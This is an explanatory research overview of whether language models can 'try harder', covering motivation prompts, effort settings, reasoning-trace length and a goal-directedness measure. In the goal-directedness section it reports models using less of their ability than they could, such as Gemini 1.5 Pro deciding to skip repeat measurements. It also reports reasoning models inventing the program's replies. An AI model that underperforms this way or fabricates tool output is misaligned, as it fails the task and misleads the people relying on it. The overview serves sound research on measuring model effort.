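GPT-4o then scored every answer from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including "effort and engagement", and the average of the seven scores was the answer's overall performance. Motivation ratings from before the task correlated with judged effort at 0.31, and ratings from after it at up to 0.44. Their correlations with answer length were weaker, between 0.18 and 0.30. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in judged effort.

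To see whether they could change motivation, Nahum and colleagues put one of ten short texts before the task. Eight of these prefixes were meant to motivate, by means such as encouragement, guilt, competition, punishment or a $1,000 reward for success. The other two described the task as meaningless or the model's effort as futile. Here are some of the results, averaged over the five models:

| Prefix | Motivation rating before the task | Judged performance | Judged effort | Length in tokens |
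|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 5.56 | 541 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.34 | 5.58 | 521 |
| $1,000 reward | 82.4 | 5.22 | 5.42 | 523 |
| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.18 | 5.43 | 569 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 4.96 | 411 |
| Task is meaningless | 55.5 | 5.00 | 5.08 | 381 |

The two demotivating prefixes lowered judged performance, judged effort and length in all five models. The motivating prefixes raised the average motivation rating but had mixed effects on the work. Nahum and colleagues therefore warn against averaging over models. In the punishment row, for example, most of the drop in performance came from Llama, whose score fell from 5.28 to 3.75.

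The motivating prefixes rarely helped individual models either. Across the 40 pairings of eight prefixes with five models, judged effort rose reliably in five. Overall performance rose reliably in one, when Gemini was told it was in a competition, and fell reliably in 28. Effort and performance sometimes moved in opposite directions. Encouragement raised GPT-4o's effort score from 5.83 to 5.97, while its performance score fell from 5.77 to 5.69.

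### One construct or one cue

Nahum and colleagues conclude that motivation is a "coherent organizing construct" for the behaviour of language models, meaning that one concept ties together what models report, which tasks they choose, and how they carry them out, much as it does in people. They don't claim that models have feelings, or even that motivation exists as a state inside them. Their best evidence is the link between ratings and choices, because the two came from separate sessions, so a model couldn't have made its choices just to stay consistent with its earlier ratings.

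On another reading, one cue shifts the ratings, style and length together, and the model need not be less motivated for this to happen. In human writing, people who call a job pointless also tend to do it briefly and badly. A model that has learned this pattern will give a low number if the cue is followed by a request for a rating, and a short, perfunctory answer if it is followed by the task itself.

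The type of task could produce much of the correlation in a similar way. The set included 169 tasks that involve physical actions and 70 that a model ought to refuse on ethical or legal grounds. A model that can't or won't do a task has reason to rate it low, and its answer will probably get a low completion score. Ratings and scores would then be correlated across tasks because both depend on whether the model can and will do the task.

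One of the physical tasks was volunteering at an animal shelter. Human participants expected people to be highly motivated to do this and AI systems to be unmotivated, but the models gave it high ratings. These ratings seem to reflect how people talk about animal shelters more than anything that would affect the models' own work. Nahum and colleagues suggest that models may learn about human motivation mainly from text that describes human behaviour.

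The effort score can't be used to decide between the readings. GPT-4o judged effort from the text of an answer alone, and its instructions reserved the top score for a response that was "exceptionally detailed, thorough" and clearly engaged. In our worked example, it would presumably give careful answers a higher effort score than casual ones, although both take the same computation. The score reflects which kind of answer the model wrote, and prompts change that under the selection view too. Judged effort is also hard to separate from judged quality, since the two correlated at 0.81.

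The results for the punishment prefix are the hardest to explain with a single construct. The prefix reliably raised the motivation ratings of four models before the task, yet it lowered judged performance and effort in all five. A defender of the construct could reply that people also choke under pressure, which is true, but then we can't predict from a higher motivation rating whether the work will get better or worse. The rival reading can explain these results, since a threat can make high ratings more likely and good answers less likely, but it could have explained the opposite results too.

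### What the word "only" adds

The view is hard to refute because every change in a model's behaviour is a change in its output distribution. If a prompt makes a model write better answers more often, it has made better answers more likely, whether or not the model weighed the reward against some downside and put more work into the task. Saying that the prompt *only* changed which answers are likely adds the claim that no such weighing took place.

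We can describe people in the same way. The American pupils whom Gneezy and colleagues paid were more likely to answer correctly once they had an envelope of dollar bills. We wouldn't conclude from this change in probabilities that they didn't try harder, because their effort produced it.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of mistake the "Redescription Fallacy", which is to argue that a system can't have a mental capacity because a simpler description of its workings is also true. A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. To rule out a capacity, we need evidence that a system fitting the simpler description couldn't have it. Similarly, Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that developers train these models to predict the next token, but objects to calling them "just" next-token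 predictors.

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) comes close to the strong view. It treats a prompt as a request for the sequence of words most likely to follow, and concludes that a model has no opinions and no intention to communicate. That conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the model computing probabilities. A chess program could compute a probability for each move by searching for a way to win, then choose a move at random according to those probabilities.

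Adding that the model "could already write" the better answer doesn't help much. According to *Taming AI Bots* (2023), a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with nonzero probability. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) found that adding four or fewer well-chosen tokens to a prompt could make some of the least likely next tokens the most likely. If nearly every text counts as something the model could already write, then the claim that prompts only select from such texts rules out almost nothing, since it would hold even for a prompt that gives away the solution.

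The view is more informative when it predicts which way a prompt will move the answers. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) requires this of any theory of prompting, and tests such predictions by keeping the inputs fixed and varying only the prompt. In our example, a researcher could define careful and casual answers before the experiment, then compare accuracy within each kind. If a promise changed the proportion of careful answers but not the accuracy of either kind, selection would explain the whole gain. She has to define the kinds first because otherwise she could always explain an improvement among careful answers by inventing a "very careful" kind.

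Such a result would still leave open why careful answers became more common, since a model that weighed the reward might choose to answer carefully more often. The best support for "only" would be effects that follow the wording of a promise and ignore the value of the outcome. Consider three sentences that a user might add to a question:

- "You will receive $1,000 if your answer is correct."
- "You will receive $1,000 whatever you answer."
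- "Nobody will receive $1,000 for this answer."

All three sentences mention the same sum, but only the first gives a reason to work harder. A flat payment shouldn't change how much effort is worthwhile, just as $20 for turning up made no difference to the pupil in the economists' model. If all three sentences improved the answers equally, and a neutral sentence of the same length did not, then the mention of money would be causing the improvement. If only the first helped, the model would at least have to be responding to the condition attached to the money.

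A difference due to wording alone is weaker evidence, because people are sensitive to wording too. Nahum and colleagues found that in four of the five models, the threat of losing money led to higher performance and effort scores than the promise of gaining it. People also tend to respond more strongly to losses than to equal gains, and no one takes this to mean they don't care about money. The promised reward was always $1,000, so the study didn't test whether a larger sum would have a larger effect. Testing that would require experiments that vary the value of the outcome.

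## The view that effort is the amount of reasoning a model writes

On this view, a model tries harder on a problem when it writes more reasoning about it. Reasoning models seem to fit this view, and some developers offer a control, often labelled "effort", that changes how much reasoning these models write.

According to the fixed-compute argument, effort requires a resource that a system can use or hold back. The reasoning trace is such a resource, because a longer trace gives the model more computation that it can use to solve the problem, and the model could have stopped sooner.

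In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested how much a trace contributes by interrupting it. They gave the reasoning model Qwen3-14B 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They cut off each trace after a set number of tokens and checked which option the model then gave the highest probability. If the model had already finished, they used the answer it had given.

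| Reasoning allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| Full trace | 76.8% |

Reasoning therefore added about 26 points. Most of the gain came early, partly because more than half of the traces were complete by 2,048 tokens. At least for this model and test, writing more helped up to a point.

### How to change the amount

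Anthropic's Claude models have an **effort setting** with up to five levels, from low to max. *Effort*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still reasons about sufficiently difficult problems, but it writes less than it would at a higher level.

Besides the reasoning trace, the setting affects the reply itself and tool calls, which are requests to other programs, for example to search the web or run code. Claude tends to make fewer tool calls at lower levels, and the setting has an effect even when reasoning is switched off. In a guide for users, Anthropic explains that at higher levels Claude may try an approach, check the result and redo what didn't work before it replies. Effort in this sense includes more than the length of a trace. A model that runs its code and reads the error message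 gets information it might not have found through any amount of reasoning.

The model receives the chosen effort level as text. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a documentation page that covers its newer models, the system writes the effort value into the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models work similarly, with three reasoning levels that differ only in the system prompt. An effort setting therefore conditions the output distribution as other prompt text does, and a higher setting makes a longer trace more likely, among other effects. It presumably differs from a user's request to work hard in that the developer trained the model to respond to it.

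In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a study of models that make decisions in several steps, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at the low effort level as at the minimal level, and over 100 times as much at medium. At low effort, it wrote about 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per step.

A **token budget** limits the amount of reasoning from outside the model. Programmers who use Claude can set a strict limit on the total number of tokens in the reasoning and the reply, but this doesn't make the model plan its work to fit. If the reasoning uses up the budget, the output may end before the answer is complete.

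Telling a model about a budget is much less effective. Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that stated a token limit and asked for concise reasoning, which made its traces 12 to 17 per cent shorter. The request for concision seems to have had some effect, but the size of the limit made almost no difference. When they raised it from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Fewer than 2 per cent of the traces stayed within the 512-token limit.

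**Forced continuation**, the opposite of a cap, makes the model keep reasoning after it would have stopped. When the model generates the marker that ends its trace, the program replaces the marker with a word such as "Wait". The longer trace is not necessarily better, and if the program does this repeatedly, accuracy can fluctuate instead of rising steadily.

With **routing**, a separate program reads each request and chooses which model should answer it. It might send simple questions to a fast model and difficult ones to a slower model that writes long traces. If the router treats "think hard" as a sign of a difficult request, a user can get more reasoning by adding those words. But the fast model didn't try harder in that case, because the request went to the slower model instead.

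The last route is a **phrase in the prompt**. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message to encourage Claude to reason, and "Answer directly without deliberating." to discourage it. Its documentation warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording, and advises developers to run a sample of requests with and without the phrase and compare how often the model reasons, how many tokens it uses, how long it takes and how good the answers are.

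It is useful to measure separately how often a model reasons and how much it writes when it does. Suppose a model writes a reasoning trace for 40 per cent of messages, and adding "think hard" to them raises this to 80 per cent. If the traces average 1,000 tokens in both cases, the average per message doubles from 400 to 800 tokens only because the model reasons more often.

| Route | What changes the amount | Can a user's wording trigger it? |
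|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | A value that the system adds to the prompt | No, but similar wording may have a similar effect |
| Hard token cap | The program stops the output | No |
| Forced continuation | The program removes the end of the trace | No |
| Routing | Another program picks the model | Only if the router takes wording into account |
| Phrase such as "think hard" | The model's own response to the prompt | Yes |

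A promised tip could therefore lengthen a trace in two ways, through the model's response to the words or through a router. A longer trace wouldn't show that the reward mattered, because "think hard" offers no reward and can also lengthen the reasoning. Even a sentence that doesn't ask for more thought can do this. In the study of nudges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when the task included a default option, possibly because the model also reasoned about the default. So a study of tips should compare the promise with both a neutral sentence and a plain request to think hard.

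### Longer traces and slower people

If the length of a trace measures effort, problems that take people longer should lead to longer traces. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, timed the people and counted the models' reasoning tokens. As MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, they didn't time the models because processing time depends more on hardware than on how much work the problem takes.

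The seven tasks ranged from arithmetic and syllogisms to visual puzzles, where the solver works out how a grid of coloured squares changes and applies the same change to a new grid. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the visual puzzles took the most time and tokens.

Hu and Wang give the main results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The correlation between trace length and human response time averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across the averages of the seven tasks. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which looks for the same pattern in content moderation decisions, reports that the correlations within tasks ranged from 0.34 to 0.89.

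The figure of 0.97 is less informative than it looks, because it comes from only seven points and averaging removes the differences between individual problems. A measure that put arithmetic at the bottom and the visual puzzles at the top would already do quite well. The within-task figure is a harder test, because it depends on whether, for example, the syllogisms that take people longer also take models longer. A correlation of 0.57 means trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times within a typical task.

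The agreement is weaker on the visual puzzles. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalyzed the published data and found rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. For DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning trace, the correlation between output length and human response time was about zero. So reasoning models tend to write more about the puzzles that take people longer, but there are many exceptions.

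### The dispute over what the correlation means

The study appeared in the journal PNAS, which then published three critical letters and a reply to each. The critics were mainly concerned with whether models reason like people, but their objections are also relevant to effort, some more than others.

Dujmović objected that a correlation between two systems' behaviour doesn't show that they work in the same way. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues accepted that they had not shown a shared mechanism, but defended the correlation as a fact about how much work different problems require, however a system does that work. This reply seems sufficient for the question of effort. Two people can both put effort into long division while using different methods, so a model wouldn't need to reason as people do to put more work into harder problems.

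Yueqing Hu, who co-wrote the later study with Wang, objected that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that influences what the model writes next without accurately describing the computation that leads to the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace can reflect how much thinking a problem requires without being a faithful record of that thinking. People who think aloud don't give a fully accurate account either. De Varda had already told MIT News that the traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right.

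This reply works if effort means the amount of computation, because a token of nonsense takes as much computation as a token of sound reasoning. It works less well if effort has to be directed at a goal, because we can't tell from the number of tokens whether the extra computation contributed to the answer.

In the third letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by running GPT-OSS-120B on six of the tasks under five conditions, including one in which they removed the reasoning trace. Changing the amount of reasoning hardly affected accuracy on five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as to add one-digit numbers, although people took longer to add the two-digit numbers.

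Vankov and colleagues suggested that a reasoning model may write more about a hard-looking problem, without making more effort, because developers trained it on data in which harder problems come with longer demonstrations. The model would be repeating that pattern rather than "allocating additional computation in response to difficulty".

The accuracy result is strong evidence that much of the reasoning on these tasks was unnecessary, but weaker evidence against the link between length and difficulty. Wang left arithmetic out of the reanalysis because the reasoning models got almost everything right, which left little room for more reasoning to improve their scores. Similarly, people who are slow at a sum would not necessarily do better with another minute, but their response times are still some evidence of which sums are hard.

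The explanation from training also leaves open whether the extra tokens are effort. A model that writes 2,000 tokens out of learned habit still does 2,000 tokens' worth of computation, and the results may help it find the answer. But the explanation casts doubt on whether the model wrote the tokens because they would help. A pupil who fills three pages because her teacher always gives three-page answers may work hard, but she has not judged how much work the question needs.

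On the easy sums, de Varda and colleagues replied that models do write more about harder problems, but that even a trivial problem gets some minimum amount of text. A large enough minimum would hide the small difference between 2 + 2 and 12 + 12.

### Changing the effort level

Hu and Wang (2026) looked at whether the match with people depends on the effort level. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six tasks from the original study, leaving out the visual puzzles. They considered three possibilities: more effort could make the models' traces more like human response times, medium effort could give the best match, or effort could make no difference.

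Changing the effort level made almost no difference to the correlations. They ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the model and task, but within any one task they were similar at all three levels. Across the task averages, the correlation was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Statistical tests gave some evidence that there was no effect but didn't rule one out, since there were only 12 pairs of values to compare.

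They also returned to arithmetic, comparing easier and harder problems in four ways: addition versus subtraction, sums without carrying versus sums with it, two numbers versus three, and one digit versus two. They made each comparison for both models, with numbers written as digits and as words, and at all three effort levels, for a total of 48. The harder problems had longer traces in 47 of them. This is better evidence than a few examples that traces get longer as problems get harder, but a difference of a few tokens was enough to count. Traces for one-digit and two-digit sums could still be nearly equal in length.

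Carrying slowed people down when the sum was in digits, but not reliably when it was in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more for carrying in digits, at every effort level, while the smaller model did not. We wouldn't expect this difference between the two formats if a model simply wrote more whenever a problem looked long or complicated.

Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens over problems, and that the effort level only sets an upper limit on how many it can write. But they say a stable correlation would be uninformative if the effort level did not change the length of the traces. They checked this before comparing the correlations and found that the length hardly changed on arithmetic, so a stable correlation there is largely uninformative. On the other tasks, the changes were small compared with the differences between tasks.

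The correlation would not have to change even if the setting worked perfectly. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of human response time. Suppose that three problems have traces of 100, 200 and 400 tokens at low effort, and that high effort triples them to 300, 600 and 1,200. Since

log(3 × length) = log 3 + log(length),

the change adds the same constant to every value and leaves the correlation exactly as it was. The model would have done three times as much computation on every problem, and the match with people would be identical. The correlation tells us how a model spreads its reasoning over problems, but nothing about how much it writes overall.

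In GPT-OSS models, the reasoning level is an instruction in the prompt, and no program cuts off the trace at a set length, so any upper limit must be something the model learned. A simpler explanation for the small changes is that most of these tasks were too easy for the level to matter. The same setting clearly changed GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the harder problems that Chen and colleagues used.

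*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) offers a test in which difficulty is harder to recognise from a problem's form. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for an observation. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that he jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. A model might learn that certain forms of syllogism usually need long answers, but nothing in this problem's form indicates how hard it is.

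Arthur gave 160 of these problems to 120 people and eight models. People took longer on problems with more words, so he adjusted the correlations for problem length. The adjusted correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, the only non-reasoning model, had the lowest correlation, at 0.20. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, had a correlation of 0.33, but the study had too few problems to reliably distinguish the two.

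A single trace was a noisy measure. When Arthur sampled 25 traces per problem from GPT-OSS-20B and averaged their lengths, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. This is a reason not to infer much from one long answer, just as we wouldn't judge a question's difficulty by how long one pupil took over it.

He also ran GPT-OSS-20B at low and high effort and divided the problems into thirds by how often people got them right.

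| GPT-OSS-20B | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human response times | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy on all 160 problems | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Accuracy on the 52 hardest problems | 53.8% | 69.2% |

The correlation hardly changed, as in Hu and Wang's study, but accuracy on the hardest third of the problems rose by 15 points, a net gain of eight problems. On the rest, the model did slightly worse at high effort. An average over all the problems would have hidden most of the benefit, which may partly explain why Vankov and colleagues saw so little effect on accuracy.

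A close match with people also doesn't guarantee good answers. In Arthur's main test, GPT-OSS-120B had the highest correlation with human response times but the lowest accuracy of the eight models.

### When more reasoning does not help

Even on difficult questions, more reasoning doesn't always help. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee et al. (2025) found that, across tasks and models, a correct answer was most likely at a certain number of reasoning tokens, and errors were more common beyond that number. They could improve accuracy by predicting the best length for a new problem and discarding answers whose reasoning traces were far from it.

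They also found that traces were longer for problems that required the model to track more successive changes, but not for problems that merely had more possible states. In a game where a ball is hidden under one of several cups, extra swaps would lengthen the trace but extra cups would not. Length therefore seems to follow one kind of difficulty more than another, and a problem could be hard in a way that adds few tokens.

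Anthropic also warns customers about too much effort. It says that its highest effort level "adds significant cost for relatively small quality gains" on most work and can lead to overthinking on some tasks. In its user guide, Anthropic describes a model that reaches a correct answer, keeps checking it, and then abandons it. The company earns money from the tokens its customers use, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

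Reasoning at greater length can also make answers less accurate if the reasoning is cut short. Carlon and colleagues compared completed low- and medium-effort traces from the GPT-OSS models with high-effort traces that they cut off at the same length. If a low-effort trace ended after 600 tokens, for example, they used the first 600 tokens of the high-effort trace for the same question. Answers from the completed traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate.

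Most of low effort's advantage at 512 tokens came from its traces having finished while the high-effort ones were still working towards an answer, so the result doesn't mean that low effort produces better reasoning. Where neither had finished, the differences were smaller and went in both directions. Given enough time, high effort could reach a higher final accuracy. Similarly, someone who plans a thorough essay may have less to hand in after ten minutes than someone who plans a short one.

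An instruction can have a similar effect. When Carlon and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer, its median trace on MMLU-Pro fell from 1,083 to 679 tokens. With a cut-off at 512 tokens, accuracy rose from 59.7 to 63.5 per cent. Some of that gain remained when they compared only traces that were still unfinished at the cut-off, so the instruction seems to have improved the early reasoning a little as well as shortening the traces. With a cut-off at 2,048 tokens, the gain was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. If effort were the amount of reasoning written, we would have to say that the model did better at the early cut-off because it tried less hard.

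Some of the text in a trace may contribute little to the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work by Weiyan Shi and other researchers on openly available reasoning models. In that work, 30 to 60 per cent of the steps in the models' traces had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions, and the models did nearly as well with half of the steps removed.

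Another test by Carlon and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that the number of tokens alone doesn't explain the benefit of a reasoning trace. When they replaced part of a trace with an equally long piece of reasoning from a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 points in both Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. Shuffling the original trace's tokens or using random ones also lowered accuracy, though by less. Every version was the same length, so the benefit of the original trace must have come from its content.

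Several research groups have reported that shorter traces tend to give better answers. Developers can therefore start several traces for the same question, stop the rest once the first few finish, and take a majority vote among the finished answers, which saves the tokens that the longest traces would have used. Chen and colleagues similarly saved tokens by voting among selected answers, though they selected them by deep-thinking ratio instead of length.

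Longer reasoning can accompany errors without causing them. A model may write more because it is stuck, then fail because the problem is too hard for it. On the visual puzzles, Wang found that failed attempts had longer traces than successful ones, even for the same puzzle. Testing whether extra reasoning helps requires changing the amount while keeping the question the same, as Arthur and Vankov and colleagues did. Their results suggest that it helps when the problem is hard enough to need it but the model can still solve it.

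### What the length of a trace measures

The length of a trace is a good measure of how much computation a given model did before it answered, but it does not measure intensity. The closest human equivalent is how long someone worked, which is what de Varda and colleagues compared it with.

The amount of reasoning written is a usable measure of effort only within one model. Different models divide text into tokens differently, and a token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. According to Anthropic, a newer model at low or medium effort often does better than an older one at high or maximum effort, so we can't predict which of two models will give the better answer from the length of their reasoning.

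Even within one model, the length of the reasoning trace doesn't measure all of the work. A model with access to tools might write a short trace and then run ten tests on its code in one run, but write a long trace and run no tests in another. Many people would say that the model made more effort in the first run. Measuring effort on such tasks would require counting all the tokens and tool calls, and even that total would not include the work done by the programs the model called.

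If a user promises a tip and the reasoning trace grows from 1,000 to 1,500 tokens on average, the model did about 50 per cent more computation on its reasoning. In that sense, it is reasonable to call the change more effort, whether or not the answer improved. But telling the model to "think hard", or adding a sentence that gave it something else to reason about, could produce the same increase.

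It would be more revealing to see which problems got the extra tokens. In Arthur's test, high effort helped on the hardest third of the problems but not on the easiest. If a model works more because success is worth more, a larger reward should lengthen its traces mainly on problems where more reasoning makes a correct answer more likely. If the reward lengthened them equally on trivial sums, the model would be writing more regardless of whether the extra reasoning could help.

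## The view that effort is the share of its ability a model uses

On another view, a model tries harder when it uses more of its ability, however many tokens that takes. The length of a reasoning trace measures how much a model wrote, but not whether it did as well as it could have. This view applies to models the psychologists' idea that effort mediates between capacity and performance.

To use this idea, we need an estimate of what the model could have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a way to get one. They call a model's tendency to use its capabilities toward the goal it was given its goal-directedness, and define it as:

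goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (return at full use of capability − random return)

The return is a model's average score on a task over many attempts, and the random return is what it would earn by choosing every action at random. A model that fully uses its capabilities gets 1, and one that does only as well as chance gets 0. A negative result means the model did worse than chance, and a result above 1 means the researchers misjudged its capabilities.

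Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. Let's say that this model would average 17.3 cm if it fully used its abilities, but its actual towers average 16.6 cm. Its goal-directedness is

(16.6 − 15.0) ÷ (17.3 − 15.0) = 1.6 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 0.70.

Simply dividing 16.6 by 17.3 would give 96 per cent, which sounds excellent until we notice that random towers would get 87 per cent.

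The height that counts as full use of a model's ability depends on the model. With perfect knowledge of the heights, the best pair out of five would average 17.5 cm, so a model that could reach 17.3 cm measures well but makes a few mistakes. A clumsier model might manage only 16.6 cm at its best, and the same towers would then score 1. Its lower ability would make its towers worse, but it would still be using all of that ability.

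### Estimating what a model could have done

Everitt and colleagues tested models in a simple world of blocks described in text. A model could reason in writing before each action, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. Each measurement was noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. A single reading of a 9 cm block is therefore typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine readings is off by about 0.3 cm. The researchers told the model in its instructions that the readings were noisy, that repeating them could improve its estimate, and that it could take as many as it liked.

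For the two-block tower, the method had four steps:

1. The researchers asked the model to estimate the height of one block, with no other goal, and recorded its error. They repeated this many times.
2. They simulated full use of that ability. For each block in a set, the simulation added one of the recorded errors to the true height, then picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest.
3. The simulation also picked two blocks at random, which gave the random return.
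4. The model did the whole task itself, and the researchers compared its towers with the simulated ones.

Suppose three blocks are really 9.2, 8.8 and 8.5 cm high, and the simulation draws errors of +0.1, −0.4 and +0.2 cm. The estimates are 9.3, 8.4 and 8.7 cm, so the simulation picks the first and third blocks. That tower is 17.7 cm high, but the best possible is 18.0 cm. Everitt and colleagues ran 10,000 such rounds for each task and setting, so their figure for full use allows for the mistakes a model makes even when it is only asked to measure.

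They used the same approach for three more tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
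| Plan and Execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | The three above, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure, plan and build | All five |

In Plan and Execute, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and the program had a 20 per cent chance of inserting a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

The eight models were Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, and with 30 random seeds that varied details such as the block heights.

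These models were from early 2025, and none wrote a separate reasoning trace in the tests. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but couldn't evaluate them systematically, because these models often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them.

### Fewer measurements in a larger task

Most of the models used less than their full ability on at least some tasks, especially those that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The choice of larger task didn't seem to matter much.

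In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. It noted that it should probably take several measurements of each, then wrote, "However, for now, I'll proceed". Three of its readings were above 10 cm, although no block in the experiment was that tall. It then used these readings to build a suboptimal pair of towers. If a person did this, we would probably say she knew how to do the job properly and didn't bother.

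Taking fewer measurements could also be sensible, because choosing the two tallest blocks requires less precision than stating a height. If two blocks are much taller than the rest, one reading of each block is enough. But a model that saved measurements this way would still build the best towers, and most of the models failed to build them. The formula allows for sensible savings because it depends on the height of the towers, not the number of readings.

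The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a different test, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Their four tasks all use the same blocks, and they would like to see it measured on hundreds of tasks in many domains.

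Unlike the motivation ratings that Nahum and colleagues collected, none of this relies on what a model reports about itself.

Everitt and colleagues also tested whether wording could change how much of its ability a model used. In the system prompt, they either urged Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" or told it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". On the Information Gathering task, the encouragement improved performance and the discouragement worsened it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below the level estimated for full use of its ability. Neither prompt offered a reward or threatened a penalty, so the test doesn't show whether incentives can also affect this shortfall.

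*GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, points out that the best models have little shortfall left to measure. It puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70, so these tasks can't show whether later models use more of their ability than Claude 3.7 does. The method also works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, where a formula or simulation can predict the overall result from performance on each part. We could not easily use it to measure how hard a model tried to write a good poem.

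### Abilities that do not combine

A model may fail at a large task because it can't combine skills it has separately. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context? (2025)* found that models shown examples of two simple operations often performed only one when a question called for both. In *XDomainBench (2026)*, problems that combined several scientific fields were harder for every model from the first turn of the conversation, which the paper attributes to insufficient capability. In cases like these, a low score would mean the researchers had overestimated what the model could do.

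Everitt and colleagues reply that the models nearly always had the right idea about how to combine the steps. In the logs, the models almost always understood that they had to measure first and then consider how to stack the blocks. On the other three tasks, the researchers did have to nudge the models so that all of them would reliably understand that their first arrangement might not be the best.

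This reply works best for the two-block tower, where the model only has to measure each block well and compare the results. It works less well for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than the others at Plan and Execute. They may have been less willing to use their skill there, or they may have lacked the ability to coordinate a plan with its execution.

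Knowing when to stop is also an ability. *CaRT (2025)* treats it as something developers can teach a model, and a model that stops measuring too early may be a poor judge of when it has enough information. More searching isn't necessarily better. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway (2026)*, agents that knew their limit on actions tended to keep going until they reached it. When the researchers raised the limit from 8 to 16, the agents roughly doubled their requests to a source that kept failing, and had no more success. It would be odd to call these extra requests a fuller use of the agents' ability.

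### Long texts and mistaken beliefs

Models often do worse as the text they have to process gets longer. In a large task, measurements, replies and earlier reasoning all add to that text, so a model might lose track of what it was doing. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies a related problem, where an agent gradually drifts from its original goal over a long run.

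Everitt and colleagues tested this explanation on the Gemini models by asking for one step at a time in a single conversation, first the height of each block in turn and then the towers. The text was at least as long as in the ordinary task, but the models generally did better, and often about as well as with the steps in separate conversations. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings. The length of the text therefore doesn't explain most of the shortfall, at least for these models.

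The order of the steps also counts against this explanation. Every model measured worse in the larger task than on its own, even though measuring comes first, when the text is shortest. Building comes last, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it about as well in the larger task as on its own. Everitt and colleagues wonder whether models become less "impatient" near the end of a task. But asking for one step at a time also tells a model exactly what to do next, so it could do better because the instructions are clearer rather than because it is more willing.

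A model can also act on a false belief. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested this in a newer reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a text map with walls and a goal, and had it walk to the goal one square at a time. They then trained a small classifier to reconstruct the map from the model's intermediate results, to estimate where the model "thought" everything was.

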